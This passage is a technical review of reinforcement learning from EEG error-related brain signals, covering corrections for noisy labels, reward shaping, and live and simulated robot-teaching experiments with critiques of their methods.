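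Prior knowledge of the task can reduce the number of extra steps caused by wrong labels. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe simulations by Schiatti and colleagues in which an agent had already learned the routes to two targets and only had to find out which one the observer wanted. It reached the target in 3 to 5 steps with perfect labels, 7 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and 15 steps with 60 per cent, a much smaller increase than would be expected from the table.

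Without such knowledge, collecting enough labels quickly becomes impractical. A robot arm moving through a grid of 21 × 21 × 11 positions with six possible moves has about 29,000 position-move pairs. Collecting 15 labels for each, at one every 1.5 seconds, would take about 180 hours. The agent therefore has to generalize from moves it has seen to similar ones, usually with a neural network.

### Using the decoder's confidence

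A yes-or-no label discards the decoder's confidence. Kim, Shin and Lee make this objection to earlier systems, and so does *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025). Suppose an observer sees the same move three times, and the decoder puts the probability of an error at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. A majority vote would label the move an error. But if the responses are independent and errors are as common as correct moves, multiplying the odds gives (0.55/0.45)² × (0.05/0.95) = 0.079, or a 7 per cent probability of an error, because the one confident reading outweighs the two doubtful ones.

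This works only if the probabilities are accurate. If a decoder assigns a 0.95 probability of error to a set of responses, but only 70 per cent of them follow errors, each mistaken label will outweigh several more accurate readings.

A simpler way to allow for doubt is to classify each response twice. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, the software examined two overlapping time windows and rewarded the robot only if it found no error in either. If the windows were independent, with f = 0.2 and m = 0.3, this rule would reduce the miss rate to 0.3² = 0.09 and raise the false-alarm rate to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. J would rise only from 0.50 to 0.55, and by less in practice because the windows share data. The rule mainly replaces misses with false alarms. This made sense in that system because, as Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues report, misses harmed its learning more.

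### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a designer knows f and m, the software can replace each noisy reward with one that has the right average. For rewards of +1 and −1, the formula that Wang, Liu and Li adapted from work on mislabelled training data gives

- (1 + f − m)/(1 − f − m) when the decoder detects no error
- −(1 − f + m)/(1 − f − m) when it detects one

With f = 0.2 and m = 0.3, these corrected rewards are 1.8 and −2.2. A correct action then earns an average of 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 2.2 = 1, and a wrong one 0.3 × 1.8 − 0.7 × 2.2 = −1, as with perfect labels. The correction removes the constant that rewarded detours. It also enlarges the random variation by the same factor as the difference between correct and wrong actions, so the labels are no more informative than before. As f + m approaches 1, the corrected rewards grow without limit in magnitude.

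Wang, Liu and Li tested the method on computer games with artificial noise and no human observers. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls, up to 200. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. When more than half of them flip, the average reward per step is negative, so the agent gets more reward by letting the pole fall early. At a noise level of 0.7, ordinary Q-learning scored 57. With the correction, it scored 178 using the true error rates and 172 using estimated ones.

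To estimate the rates, the software treats the most common reward for each combination of state and action as the true one and counts how often the others occur. This requires many repetitions of the same move, which a human observer can seldom provide. The designer of a brain-based system could instead measure f and m during calibration, but they may change afterwards. If the observer's attention drifts, for example, and f falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while m rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the old correction gives correct actions an average reward of 1.4 and wrong ones −0.2. The ranking is still right, but every move now carries a bonus of 0.6, so detours again increase the total reward.

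*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) handles rewards that can take any value by dividing their range into intervals and describing the noise as the probability that a reward moves from one interval to another. This model covers noise that changes which policy is best, and it could describe the noise from a decoder that reports probabilities.

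### Adding feedback without changing the goal

If the task has a reward of its own, even a rare one, the designer can add the observer's feedback in a form that cannot change which policy is best. This technique, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, these additions sum to the potential of the final state minus that of the first, whatever route the agent takes. If the square next to the target has a potential of 0.7 and the one behind it 0.4, stepping away costs 0.3 and stepping back earns 0.3, so the detour gains nothing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same for any choice of Φ. Wrong labels can therefore give the agent bad advice and slow it down, but if it keeps exploring, the task reward will eventually correct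 it.

The technique has two limitations when used with brain feedback. Decoders label actions, so the software must first estimate from those labels how good each state is. The added rewards also cannot change the goal, so without a separate task reward every policy would be equally good.

Most designers multiply the decoded signal by a weight and add it directly to the task reward, which loses this guarantee. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* varied the weight for a simulated seven-joint arm reaching past obstacles. With some weights, the arm at times succeeded more often than with the task reward alone. The best weight sped up learning for every participant, but it was chosen by comparing results for those same participants, so it may work less well for a new person.

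### Learning from games watched beforehand

Xu and colleagues reduced the time people spent watching by collecting all the feedback before the agent started to learn. Their main experiments had five participants and three simple video games: moving a cursor to a target (Wobble), catching a falling egg (Catch), and the maze. The program made a move every 1.5 seconds, and each person watched each game for less than 15 minutes.

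Xu and colleagues used a Riemannian classifier with xDAWN filters as their decoder. Training an agent on a task should not require knowing the task's solution, so they tested whether a decoder calibrated on one game would work on another. On the maze, the average AUC was 89 per cent when the decoder was trained on the maze itself, 81 per cent when trained on Catch, and 69 per cent when trained on Wobble.

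Learning then proceeded in four steps.

1. A search program played 10 or 20 games of the maze, mixing promising moves with ones it had seldom tried. The participant watched all of them, and the decoder labelled every move.
2. The software fitted a model of the participant as a player who usually chooses good moves. The model gives each action a value Q(s,a) and a probability that rises exponentially with this value. Fitting raises the probability of the moves the participant seemed to approve of and lowers that of the others.
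3. The software derived an extra reward from these values, Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′), after smoothing them with a term that depends only on the state.
4. The agent learned from the task reward, which depended only on winning or losing, plus the extra reward multiplied by 3e^(−n/80), where n is the number of games played.

The fitting rule limits the effect of each wrong label. It adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to the labels, so no label can change the total by more than 1. The more common rule adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, so a single label with a very low probability can outweigh dozens that match the model's predictions.

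The extra reward combines a potential-based part with a penalty for every action other than the one the model rates highest. Because the penalty is not potential-based, wrong labels can change the agent's goal for a time. But the extra reward's weight falls from 3 at the start to 0.15 after 240 games, so the task reward comes to dominate.

With this method, agents learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as without brain feedback. They needed about 506 labels on average, or 13 minutes of watching. Xu and colleagues compared this with a system that requested a label on every move during learning and subtracted a penalty for each detected error. It needed 2,070 labels, four times as many, and learned more slowly. Each result was averaged over ten training runs, which at 2,070 labels per run would have taken more than eight hours of watching per person, so the comparison system must have reused recorded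 responses. With both systems, participants did not watch an agent as it learned from their reactions.

Xu and colleagues also compared the decoder with button presses. They paid online workers to watch a maze program and press one key for correct moves and another for errors. At one move every 1.5 seconds, workers who answered at least half the time labelled 74 per cent of the correct moves and 53 per cent of the errors correctly. The decoder averaged 70 and 73 per cent, which gives a J of 0.43, compared with 0.27 for the buttons. Button presses can therefore be unreliable labels, at least when people have to hurry. But anonymous workers may pay less attention than laboratory volunteers, so a fair test would have the same people use both methods. Missed presses also seem to count as wrong answers.

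### Feedback as a guide to exploration

*Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (Akinola, Wang and colleagues, Columbia University, 2019) used an observer's feedback only to help a robot find the task's own reward. The simulated robot had to cross an 11 by 12 metre room without hitting anything. It earned +100 at the goal, −100 for a collision and −1 for any other move. Each move was a step forward or a turn left or right, and the shortest route took 17 to 19 moves.

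When the reward is this sparse, random exploration almost never succeeds. An agent choosing at random from three options has a 1 in 387 million chance of picking 18 correct moves in a row. A policy that picks the correct move 80 per cent of the time does so about once in 56 attempts. Both chances of reaching the goal are higher in practice because a robot can recover from a wrong turn. Even a mediocre guide can therefore help an agent reach the reward often when it would otherwise rarely do so.

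Seven people each watched the robot move at random for 20 minutes, while the software recorded about 600 responses and computed the correct moves with a route-planning program. After a short test of the decoder, each person watched for another 25 minutes while the robot learned from the decoded responses. A small neural network learned to predict the probability that the observer would approve of each action, and the robot took the action with the highest probability. Because the robot only compares actions available in the same state, adding a constant to every label does not change its choice, and it gains nothing by prolonging the episode.

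The observer's work then ended, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned from the task reward alone. The feedback policy controlled the robot in 80 per cent of episodes at first, and this share fell steadily to zero by halfway through training. Mistakes in the brain labels could affect which routes the robot tried, but not the reward it finally maximized.

The method worked for the five participants whose decoders were 60 to 67 per cent accurate and failed for the two whose decoders were 56 and 57 per cent accurate. In simulations with artificial mistakes, feedback also became useful at about 60 per cent accuracy, while the agent did not learn the task from the sparse reward alone. These results agree with the 1/J² rule, by which a decoder at 56 per cent needs nearly three times as many labels as one at 60 per cent. Akinola and colleagues plot the learning curves for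 the five successful participants but do not quantify the speed-up. A hand-written reward based on distance and direction also solved the task, so the method is mainly useful where nobody can write such a reward.

A learned model of the observer does not always compensate for unreliable labels. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe a study by Luo and colleagues in which 12 people watched four harder simulated tasks, including a running cheetah and a walking ant. The software trained a model to predict the reward from brain responses, with 70 per cent detection accuracy. Agents that learned from this model did worse on every task than agents trained on answers to explicit queries. Unlike the robot in the Columbia study, these agents had no task reward to correct the model's mistakes.

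### Asking only when the agent is unsure

The Columbia robot requested feedback on every move, including moves it already knew. In a follow-up, *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2020), the robot requested feedback only when it was unsure. It made familiar moves at full speed and slowed down for the others so that the observer could judge them.

For each action, a neural network estimates two amounts of evidence, g that the action is good and b that it is bad. From these the software computes

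probability that the action is good = (g + 1)/(g + b + 2)

confidence = (g + b)/(g + b + 2)

With no evidence, the probability is 0.5 and the confidence is 0. With g = 3 and b = 1, both are 0.67. The robot asks for feedback if its confidence is below a threshold, which was 0.4 or 0.5 in the simulations. One weakness is that confidence depends on the amount of evidence and not on whether the evidence is consistent. With g = b = 5, the probability that the action is good is still 0.5, but the confidence is 0.83, so the robot stops asking.

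The software also keeps a second store of labels that match the network's confident predictions, and trains on both stores. In simulations, 80 per cent of the labels in this second store were correct when the feedback was 60 per cent accurate, and 88 per cent were correct when it was 70 per cent accurate. This works because random mistakes tend to contradict the majority. But if the decoder consistently misreads one kind of move, the wrong labels will agree with each other and stay in the store.

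In this harder task, a simulated robot arm had to carry a block around an obstacle in the grid of 29,000 combinations described above, and the shortest route took 33 to 41 moves. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal failed every time because the arm pushed straight towards it and could not get past the obstacle. With simulated feedback, Wang, Shi and colleagues used 300 labels at 70 per cent accuracy and 1,000 at 60 per cent, close to the fourfold increase that the 1/J² rule predicts. Requesting feedback on every move instead lowered the score of the policy learned from feedback by 43 per cent at the higher accuracy and 55 per cent at the lower.

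Six people then gave real feedback, watching the robot learn live for 30 one-minute sessions after 20 one-minute calibration sessions. As before, the resulting policy guided a second stage in which the robot learned from the task reward without them. The method worked for four participants and failed for two, whose decoders were only about 51 per cent accurate. Under the 1/J² rule, a decoder that weak needs 2,500 times as many labels as a perfect one, and no choice of questions could reduce the number enough to compensate. The article gives no overall speed-up for the successful four. It also compares selective questions with constant ones only in simulation, where mistakes were random, so how much selective questions helped real observers is uncertain.

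## Live experiments in which agents learn from an observer's brain

In a live, or closed-loop, experiment, the observer's response to one move changes what the agent does next, and so what the observer sees and responds to. This can help or hinder learning. As a robot makes fewer mistakes, each one may surprise the observer more and produce a stronger ErrP. But a misread response can lead to a series of bad moves, which the observer comes to expect and reacts to less. Recordings made in advance can't show either effect, because the people recorded watched a different sequence of moves.

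### From a cursor to a robot arm

In *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (2010), Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez proposed using brain activity as a reward for robots. They argued that programmers can't always write down a suitable reward, and that brain responses may capture an individual user's preferences. They distinguished several levels of error in single brain responses and used the resulting rewards to learn new tasks similar to the original one. A graded reward can penalise a large error more than a small one, but most later live experiments have used only two labels, error and no error.

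In the 2015 experiments by Iturrate and colleagues, 12 people each taught a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real robot arm, on separate days. The controller started every run untrained, made 100 moves and received one brain label after each. Whenever the device reached the target, the software put it in a new starting position and the controller kept what it had learned. The table gives averages for the targets that people had also seen during calibration.

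| | Cursor | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Moves available at each position | up to 2 | up to 4 | up to 4 |
| Live decoding accuracy | 73.8% | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Times the device reached the target | 12.4 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| Times it would do so by moving at random | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Final route length (shortest route = 1) | 1.19 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

The cursor's final routes were about as short as the controller's random moves allowed. The controller always made at least a fifth of its moves at random, and half of a cursor's random moves go the wrong way. Even a controller that had learned the correct direction would therefore have made 10 per cent of its moves in the wrong one. It would have advanced 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 positions per move on average and needed 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many moves as the shortest route.

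The two arms also learned to reach targets on the left and right, although calibration had used only targets at the top and bottom. They reached the new targets 14.4 and 12.5 times per run, about as often as the old ones, so the decoders probably did not rely on the direction of movement.

Iturrate and colleagues found no significant change in decoding accuracy during a run, even though the devices made fewer errors as they learned. This is reassuring because, under both the prediction-error and surprise theories, a decoder calibrated on rare errors could fail when errors are common. However, a cursor that moves at random is wrong only about half the time, so the experiment did not test the harder case of an agent that makes mostly wrong moves.

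These volunteers knew they were teaching the device and had been told to judge every move. In *Neuroadaptive technology enables implicit cursor control based on medial prefrontal cortex activity* (2016), Zander, Krol and colleagues steered a cursor using the brain responses of people who didn't know they were influencing it. This kind of teaching requires less of observers, but people can't consent to giving feedback they don't know about. The task was also simple. *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training* (Vukelić, Bui and colleagues, 2023) lists the experiment among earlier systems that needed feedback throughout learning or worked only in simple, mostly discrete settings.

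### A hundred labels for seven decisions

A perfect teacher would have needed seven labels to teach the cursor task. The observer's brain supplied 100, about 14 times as many. The target was at one end of a row of nine positions, and from the far end the cursor could move only one way. At each of the seven positions in between, the controller had to learn whether to go left or right. One reliable label per position settles this whichever way the cursor moves, because if one direction is wrong, the other must be correct.

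The controller needed most of the extra labels to overcome decoding errors. At 73.8 per cent accuracy, a label carries 0.17 bits when half the moves are wrong, so 100 labels carry as much information as 17 perfect ones. If the 100 labels were spread evenly over the eight positions outside the target, each position would get 12 or 13. A majority vote of 13 labels is right 97 per cent of the time. In practice, the cursor visits some positions more than others, and each label becomes less informative as wrong moves become rarer, so the real margin was smaller.

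The same calculation helps to explain why the arms took longer routes. Apart from the target, an arm had 12 positions with up to four moves each. With perfect labels, it might need three per position to find a good move, or 36 in total. At 74.3 per cent accuracy, 100 brain labels carry about as much information as 18 perfect ones. The arms could still reach the target often because they didn't need the best move at every position.

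Both kinds of device would have needed fewer labels if the controller had been programmed with where each move led. The cursor's target was always at one of two ends, so such a controller would only have had to learn which end the observer wanted. A single perfect label would be enough to identify the target, and 11 brain labels would identify it with about 95 per cent certainty.

Schiatti and colleagues tested a similar task live in 2018, with a robot arm that moved along a row of positions towards a target on a screen. Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, report that decoding was only about 60 per cent accurate, but that the robot's learning settled after about nine iterations. Giving people a touch signal as well as visual feedback reduced the number of iterations but did not improve the decoding.

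The 100 cursor moves took about four minutes, after an average of 25 minutes of calibration. A person could have indicated the target in a second by pressing a button. The experiment is therefore most relevant to people who can't press one, but all 12 volunteers were able-bodied.

### Teaching a robot what gestures mean

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, people directed a robot arm with hand gestures, and the robot had to learn which of three actions (left, right or forward) each gesture called for. A sensor measured the direction of the palm and how far the hand was closed. Seven people used a simulated arm and followed on-screen instructions. A second group of seven, including two people from the first, used a real arm and chose the gestures themselves.

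The robot used a method called LinUCB, which gives every action a score and picks the action with the highest:

score = θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x describes the gesture, and θ·x is the reward the robot expects if it responds with this action. The second term is a bonus for actions the robot has seldom tried after similar gestures, and the matrix A records those earlier tries. The constant α scales the bonus and was 2 in this experiment. If the robot always sees the same gesture, the bonus for an action it has tried n times is 2/√(1 + n).

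The reward was 1 if the decoder found no error and 0 if it found one. In the simple case, an action that earns 1 on its first try scores 0.5 + 1.41 = 1.91, and an action that earns 0 scores 1.41. A missed error therefore gives a wrong action the higher score meant for a correct one. A false alarm gives a correct action the same score as a wrong one, so the robot will soon try both again. This fits the results, in which missed errors generally did more harm than false alarms.

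The simulated arm chose the wrong action in an average of 9.6 of 90 trials, and the real arm in 4.9 of 60. Random choices would have been wrong about 60 and 40 times, respectively. The simulated arm made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first.

However, before each session, the researchers trained the robot on three examples of each gesture from another person, with simulated perfect feedback. With such feedback, the robot needed at most two labels to find the right one of three actions for a gesture, or six for all three gestures, so these nine examples could have taught it the whole mapping before it received any brain labels. It still had to recognise a new person's gestures, and the improvement within sessions suggests that it kept learning. One participant also taught the simulated robot without this pretraining, and learning remained stable.

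The robot's success also left few errors on which to test the decoder. The real arm made only 34 across all seven people. Five people saw four or five errors each, and the decoder detected them all. The other two saw six and seven, and the decoder missed three for each person. For someone who saw four errors, a single miss would have lowered balanced accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, so the average of 90 per cent is less certain than it looks.

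In the 2020 follow-up, *Flexible online adaptation of learning strategy using EEG-based reinforcement signals*, Kim, Kirchner and Kirchner had eight people use three gestures for about 30 trials and then introduce a fourth, for "upward", at a time of their choosing. The robot started some sessions with one or two of the pairings already learned and others with none.

A robot that started from nothing made many more mistakes in the first third of the session. It improved significantly in the second third, even though people had introduced the new gesture by then. A robot with a head start made few mistakes throughout, with a slight, statistically insignificant rise after the new gesture appeared. This shows that the robot could add a gesture to those it already knew, but not whether it could unlearn an old one, because no gesture changed its meaning.

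Kim and colleagues also found that the robot made more mistakes in sessions with more decoding errors. The correlation was 0.89 without the head start and 0.68 with it. They conclude that better decoding leads to better learning, which is plausible, but the robot's mistakes could also cause decoding errors. More mistakes give the decoder more errors to miss, and an observer who sees frequent mistakes may respond to them less strongly. Either explanation would predict the pattern in the sessions without a head start, where the decoder missed more errors but did not raise significantly more false alarms. All the observers also began with the head-start condition, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison.

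### A robot and a person who adapt to each other

In the experiments above, the person knew what the robot should do, but Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), in *Human-agent co-adaptation using error-related potentials*, designed a game with no correct behaviour. A small humanoid robot secretly chose one of three objects, then moved its gaze between the objects and the person every 0.4 seconds. The person pressed a key to guess the object, and a light on the robot's forehead revealed its choice. If the choice did not match the guess, the person's brain tended to produce an ErrP.

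At first, the robot picked every gaze shift at random, so its behaviour gave no clue to the object. After each game, it adjusted the probability of every gaze shift it had just made:

new probability = old probability + 0.1 × R × number of times it made the shift

R was +1 if the decoder found no error and −1 if it found one. The software then rescaled the probabilities so that they added up to 1. Suppose that, when looking at the person, the robot could look at any of three objects next or keep looking at the person, each with a probability of 0.25. It then looked from the person to the chosen object three times and to another object once. If the decoder finds no error, the probability rises to 0.55 for the chosen object and 0.35 for the other object it looked at, while the remaining two stay at 0.25. After rescaling, the four probabilities are 0.39, 0.25, 0.18 and 0.18.

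A single label therefore changes a whole sequence of behaviour. Games average about 15 gaze shifts, so this saves many labels. However, the label also rewards shifts that had nothing to do with the correct guess, and the robot needs further games to correct this.

Ehrlich and Cheng tested 16 people and analysed the 13 whose decoders worked after calibration. Live decoding was 81.8 per cent accurate on average. Over 50 games, the median share of correct guesses rose from about one-third to between 70 and 90 per cent, and people needed 15 to 27 per cent fewer gaze shifts before they guessed. Ehrlich and Cheng counted a run as successful if the person guessed at least 70 per cent correctly in three consecutive blocks of ten games. Ten people had at least one successful run, but only 16 of the 39 runs with recorded guesses were successful.

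People could not have improved at guessing the object through their own learning alone, because the robot's gaze at first contained no information about it. But correct labels may not have been necessary either, since random drift might have made the robot's habits distinctive enough for a person to learn to read. The three people whose decoders failed provide a rough test of this. The robot changed its behaviour with them too, following mostly uninformative labels, and their guesses did not noticeably improve. A run with deliberately random labels for everyone would have been a stronger test.

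The robots developed two main behaviours. Some kept looking at the chosen object, and others looked back and forth between it and the person, as if nodding towards it. The first resembles the behaviour that Ehrlich and Cheng had programmed for the 150 calibration games, so people may have rewarded what they had learned to expect. The back-and-forth looking had not occurred during calibration, which supports the view that it developed through the interaction between robot and person.

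The keypresses also showed whether each guess was correct, so the computer could have given the robot a perfect label after every game. A run with these labels would have measured how much decoding errors slowed learning. Ehrlich and Cheng instead included a run without keypresses, in which people only watched and guessed silently. In a few cases the robot still developed one of the two habits, but without recorded guesses the researchers could not measure whether people understood it better.

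### Brain labels against a keyboard

Vukelić and colleagues made the most direct comparison with deliberate feedback. They adapted Akinola and colleagues' navigation method for a simulated robot arm that had to carry a block past a wall to a target. The arm could move left, right, forward, backward, up or down.

The first test compared a dry electrode cap with a gel one to see whether the dry cap would be good enough. With EEGNet as the decoder, the AUC was 91 per cent with either 64 or 16 gel electrodes and 84 per cent with 20 dry ones. Nine people wore the gel cap and seven others the dry one, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the groups.

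Six more people then taught the robot, three wearing the dry cap and three pressing "y" or "n". Each gave 1,000 labels, from which a neural network learned live which moves the person approved of. As in the study by Akinola and colleagues, this network then guided the early exploration of an agent that learned only from the task reward. The agent trained for 8,000 episodes. Vukelić and colleagues also trained agents using keyboard labels, 30 per cent of which they had reversed at random. The score combines how often the agent succeeded with how direct its route was, and a perfect score is 1.

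| Source of the early guidance | Average score |
|---|---|
| Brain labels, decoder AUC 77% | 0.59 |
| Brain labels, decoder AUC 65% | 0.33 |
| Brain labels, decoder AUC 53% | 0.60 |
| Keyboard labels, three people | 0.65, 0.62 and 0.63 |
| The same people's labels with 30% reversed | 0.69, 0.48 and 0.67 |
| None (task reward only) | 0.23 |

Vukelić and colleagues conclude that brain labels significantly speed up learning and can match explicit feedback. The results from two of the three participants support this. But the best result with brain labels came from the worst decoder, which was barely better than chance.

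One possible explanation is that the decoder was better than its score. Vukelić and colleagues tested each decoder on only 60 responses, 15 per cent of the 400 collected for calibration, so an AUC of 53 per cent is compatible with a true value from about 38 to 68 per cent. Another is that the guidance helped for reasons unrelated to the person's judgments. For instance, the software used the simulator's record of collisions to choose training examples for the network that learned from the labels. Vukelić and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by training a network on random labels and using it as a guide. The experiment also had only three people in each group, too few to establish that the two kinds of feedback work equally well.

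### When the robot misreads the observer

In the 2017 experiment by Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, the robot used ErrPs to correct single choices between two targets, not to learn. Ehrlich and Cheng put its live decoding accuracy at about 65 per cent, in four people. The robot switched targets if the decoder detected an error and otherwise kept its choice, so it ended at the right target whenever the decoder was correct. If the decoder was equally accurate after right and wrong choices, the robot would have ended at the right target about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent without any correction.

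When the decoder misreads the observer's first response, the arm either leaves the correct target or carries on towards the wrong one. The observer can see this mistake, and their brain tends to produce a second ErrP. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues estimated from an offline analysis that a robot could classify this second response with about 80 per cent accuracy. If the arm changed its choice again whenever the decoder detected a second ErrP, its final choice would depend on the last reading and would be right about 80 per cent of the time.

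*Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* notes that this works only with two options, because an ErrP does not show which other choice is right. In a 2020 experiment by DelPreto and colleagues, the supervisor instead indicated the correction with a left or right hand gesture, which the robot detected from muscle activity. The robot chose the correct drilling target in 97.3 per cent of trials. But ErrP detection, tested on two people, was only about 54 per cent accurate, so the gestures probably contributed much more to this result than the brain signals did.

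### What the experiments have in common

The live learning experiments used different tasks and algorithms, but all gave the agent only a few choices. The participant numbers in the table include only people whose results the researchers analysed and, for Vukelić and colleagues, only those who gave brain labels.

| Experiment | People | Choices per decision | Brain labels per run | Main comparison |
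|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iturrate and colleagues, 2015 | 12 | up to 4 | 100 | Random moves |
| *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, simulated arm | 7 | 3 | 90 | First and second half of the session |
| *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, real arm | 7 | 3 | 60 | Earlier and later trials |
| Ehrlich and Cheng | 13 | 4 | 50 | Guessing at random |
| Kim and colleagues | 8 | 4 | usually 90 | With and without a head start |
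| Vukelić and colleagues | 3 | 6 | 1,000 | Keyboard labels; task reward alone |

Most of the comparisons are with chance or with the agent's own earlier performance. They can show that brain labels contain enough information for an agent to improve despite errors in live decoding, which could have prevented learning. But they can't establish whether brain labels are better than other feedback the same person could give. Only Vukelić and colleagues included keyboard feedback, and it came from different people than the brain labels did.

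The averages also leave out some of the people for whom the method failed. Three of the 16 people whom Ehrlich and Cheng tested had decoders no better than chance. In live experiments, learning failed for two of the seven participants tested by Akinola and colleagues and two of the six tested by Wang, Shi and colleagues. In total, the method failed for 7 of 29 people, or about a quarter. These groups are small, and Ehrlich and Cheng found noisy recordings in two of the failed calibrations, which better equipment or a second session might have fixed. A designer would still need another form of feedback for people whose responses the software can't read.

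The experimenters also made it easy to tell when observers would respond. The agents moved in separate steps, often with a pause of a second or more, or revealed their decision with a light. Observers did little but watch and, in some experiments, signal to the robot, whereas people at work or at home have other things to think about. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and harder arithmetic weakened their responses to unexpected stops. In another experiment, participants explored a large virtual maze with a robot. Some became bored in the second half, and their ErrPs grew smaller.

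Achanccaray and colleagues searched four databases in October 2025 for studies that used ErrPs in human-robot collaboration. All 13 eligible articles reported laboratory experiments, and most of the robots' mistakes were planned. They put average detection accuracy at 54 to 87.2 per cent, although *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, one of the 13, reports 90 and 91 per cent.

The review classifies five of its 13 articles as analysing the brain signals only after the experiment. Another six, published by three research groups between 2017 and 2020, describe robots that learned from ErrPs detected live. The review's search terms required a connection with human-robot interaction, so it missed some of the work on prostheses and simulated agents. But its results suggest that little new work on live learning in human-robot collaboration has appeared since 2020.

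In the only 2025 article among the 13, Omer and colleagues had people supervise a mobile robot in a simulator. When the robot detected an ErrP, it corrected itself by planning a new path. People completed more of the task this way than with a system that read their responses to flickering lights, but they were less engaged. Low engagement could become a problem in longer sessions if it weakens the ErrP, as boredom did in the maze.

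A more basic limitation is that the experimenters usually decided what counted as an error. In the experiment by Vukelić and colleagues, a green arrow showed the correct direction before each move, so the observer only had to notice whether the arm followed it. A robot that learns from these responses is learning a route the experimenter chose. People had more freedom with the real arm in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, where they chose each gesture themselves, and in the guessing game, where no gaze pattern was wrong. But even in those two experiments, the researchers had calibrated the decoders on errors they had planned.

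In *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* (2021), Batzianoulis and colleagues combined ErrPs with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function behind a person's behaviour or judgments. This approach is better suited to tasks in which people want different things. For example, a robot could use ErrPs to estimate how far from a glass a particular person wants it to stay, and apply that estimate to every route near a glass. Each label would then affect many positions instead of one entry in a table. But because two people may want different distances, researchers can't check the result against a route-planning program and have to find out separately what each person prefers.

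## Simulations that use recorded or predicted brain signals

The live experiments gave agents at most about 1,000 brain labels per run. A simulated robot arm may need 150,000 training steps, which would take 83 hours if an observer took two seconds to react to each one. Some researchers therefore remove the observer from training and either replay brain responses recorded earlier or fit a model that predicts the response to a given scene. The agent can then train as long as needed, but it makes moves that nobody has seen, so researchers who replay responses have to decide which recording goes with which move.

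Recorded brain responses are easy to replay in a small game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) decoded people's error responses to particular state-action pairs in Atari-type games and used them as an extra reward. In a maze with a few dozen squares, software could look up how a person reacted to a left turn on a given square and replay that response whenever the agent made the same turn. A robot arm with seven joints almost never repeats a position exactly, so its moves rarely match a recording.

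### A simulated arm and recordings of another robot

In July 2025, Kim, Shin and Lee trained a simulated arm to pick up a red can and carry it past four obstacles to a marked spot. They compared three rewards: a sparse reward that counted only successes and collisions, a dense reward that added an engineered bonus for staying close to an ideal path, and a third that added the decoded EEG signal, 1 − p, to the sparse reward. The table gives the share of attempts in which the arm completed the task.

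| Training steps | Sparse reward | Dense reward | Sparse reward plus EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 to 150,000 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Kim, Shin and Lee conclude that EEG feedback works about as well as the dense reward. The arm's routes improved less than its success rate. In the last phase, path efficiency (the length of the ideal route divided by the length of the actual one) was 0.59 with EEG, 0.60 with the sparse reward and 0.74 with the dense one. The researchers explain that they aimed to follow people's preferences, such as keeping well clear of obstacles, rather than find the shortest route.

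However, none of the people whose EEG they used had watched the arm. The recordings came from 12 participants in an experiment reported in *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018). A white square appeared to the left or right of a small humanoid robot's head, or above it, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. The robot then turned its head towards the square or, in about 35 per cent of trials, in a wrong direction. These recordings can show how people respond when a robot looks the wrong way, but not how close they would like an arm to come to a bottle.

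The decoder, an EEGNet trained on the other participants' data, classified most people's responses with 70 to 90 per cent accuracy. Calling every head turn correct would give about 65 per cent. Ehrlich and Cheng's own decoder had averaged 69 per cent for the robot and 91 per cent for a cursor moving on the screen.

The experiment also displayed a frame around the square about 330 milliseconds after the robot's head began to turn, green if the robot was right and red if it was wrong. Kim, Shin and Lee used two-second windows, which include the brain's response to the frame, so their decoder may have learned partly to distinguish red from green.

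### Which recording goes with which move

Kim, Shin and Lee write that a "streaming ring buffer" supplied the decoder with "time-aligned epochs". A ring buffer is a fixed-size store that overwrites its oldest contents, and an epoch is a segment of recording taken around an event. Here the event was the humanoid turning its head, and they give no rule for choosing an epoch when the arm moves. Suzie Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, contains the same description and results. The November 2025 follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, describes the epochs as "streamed sequentially".

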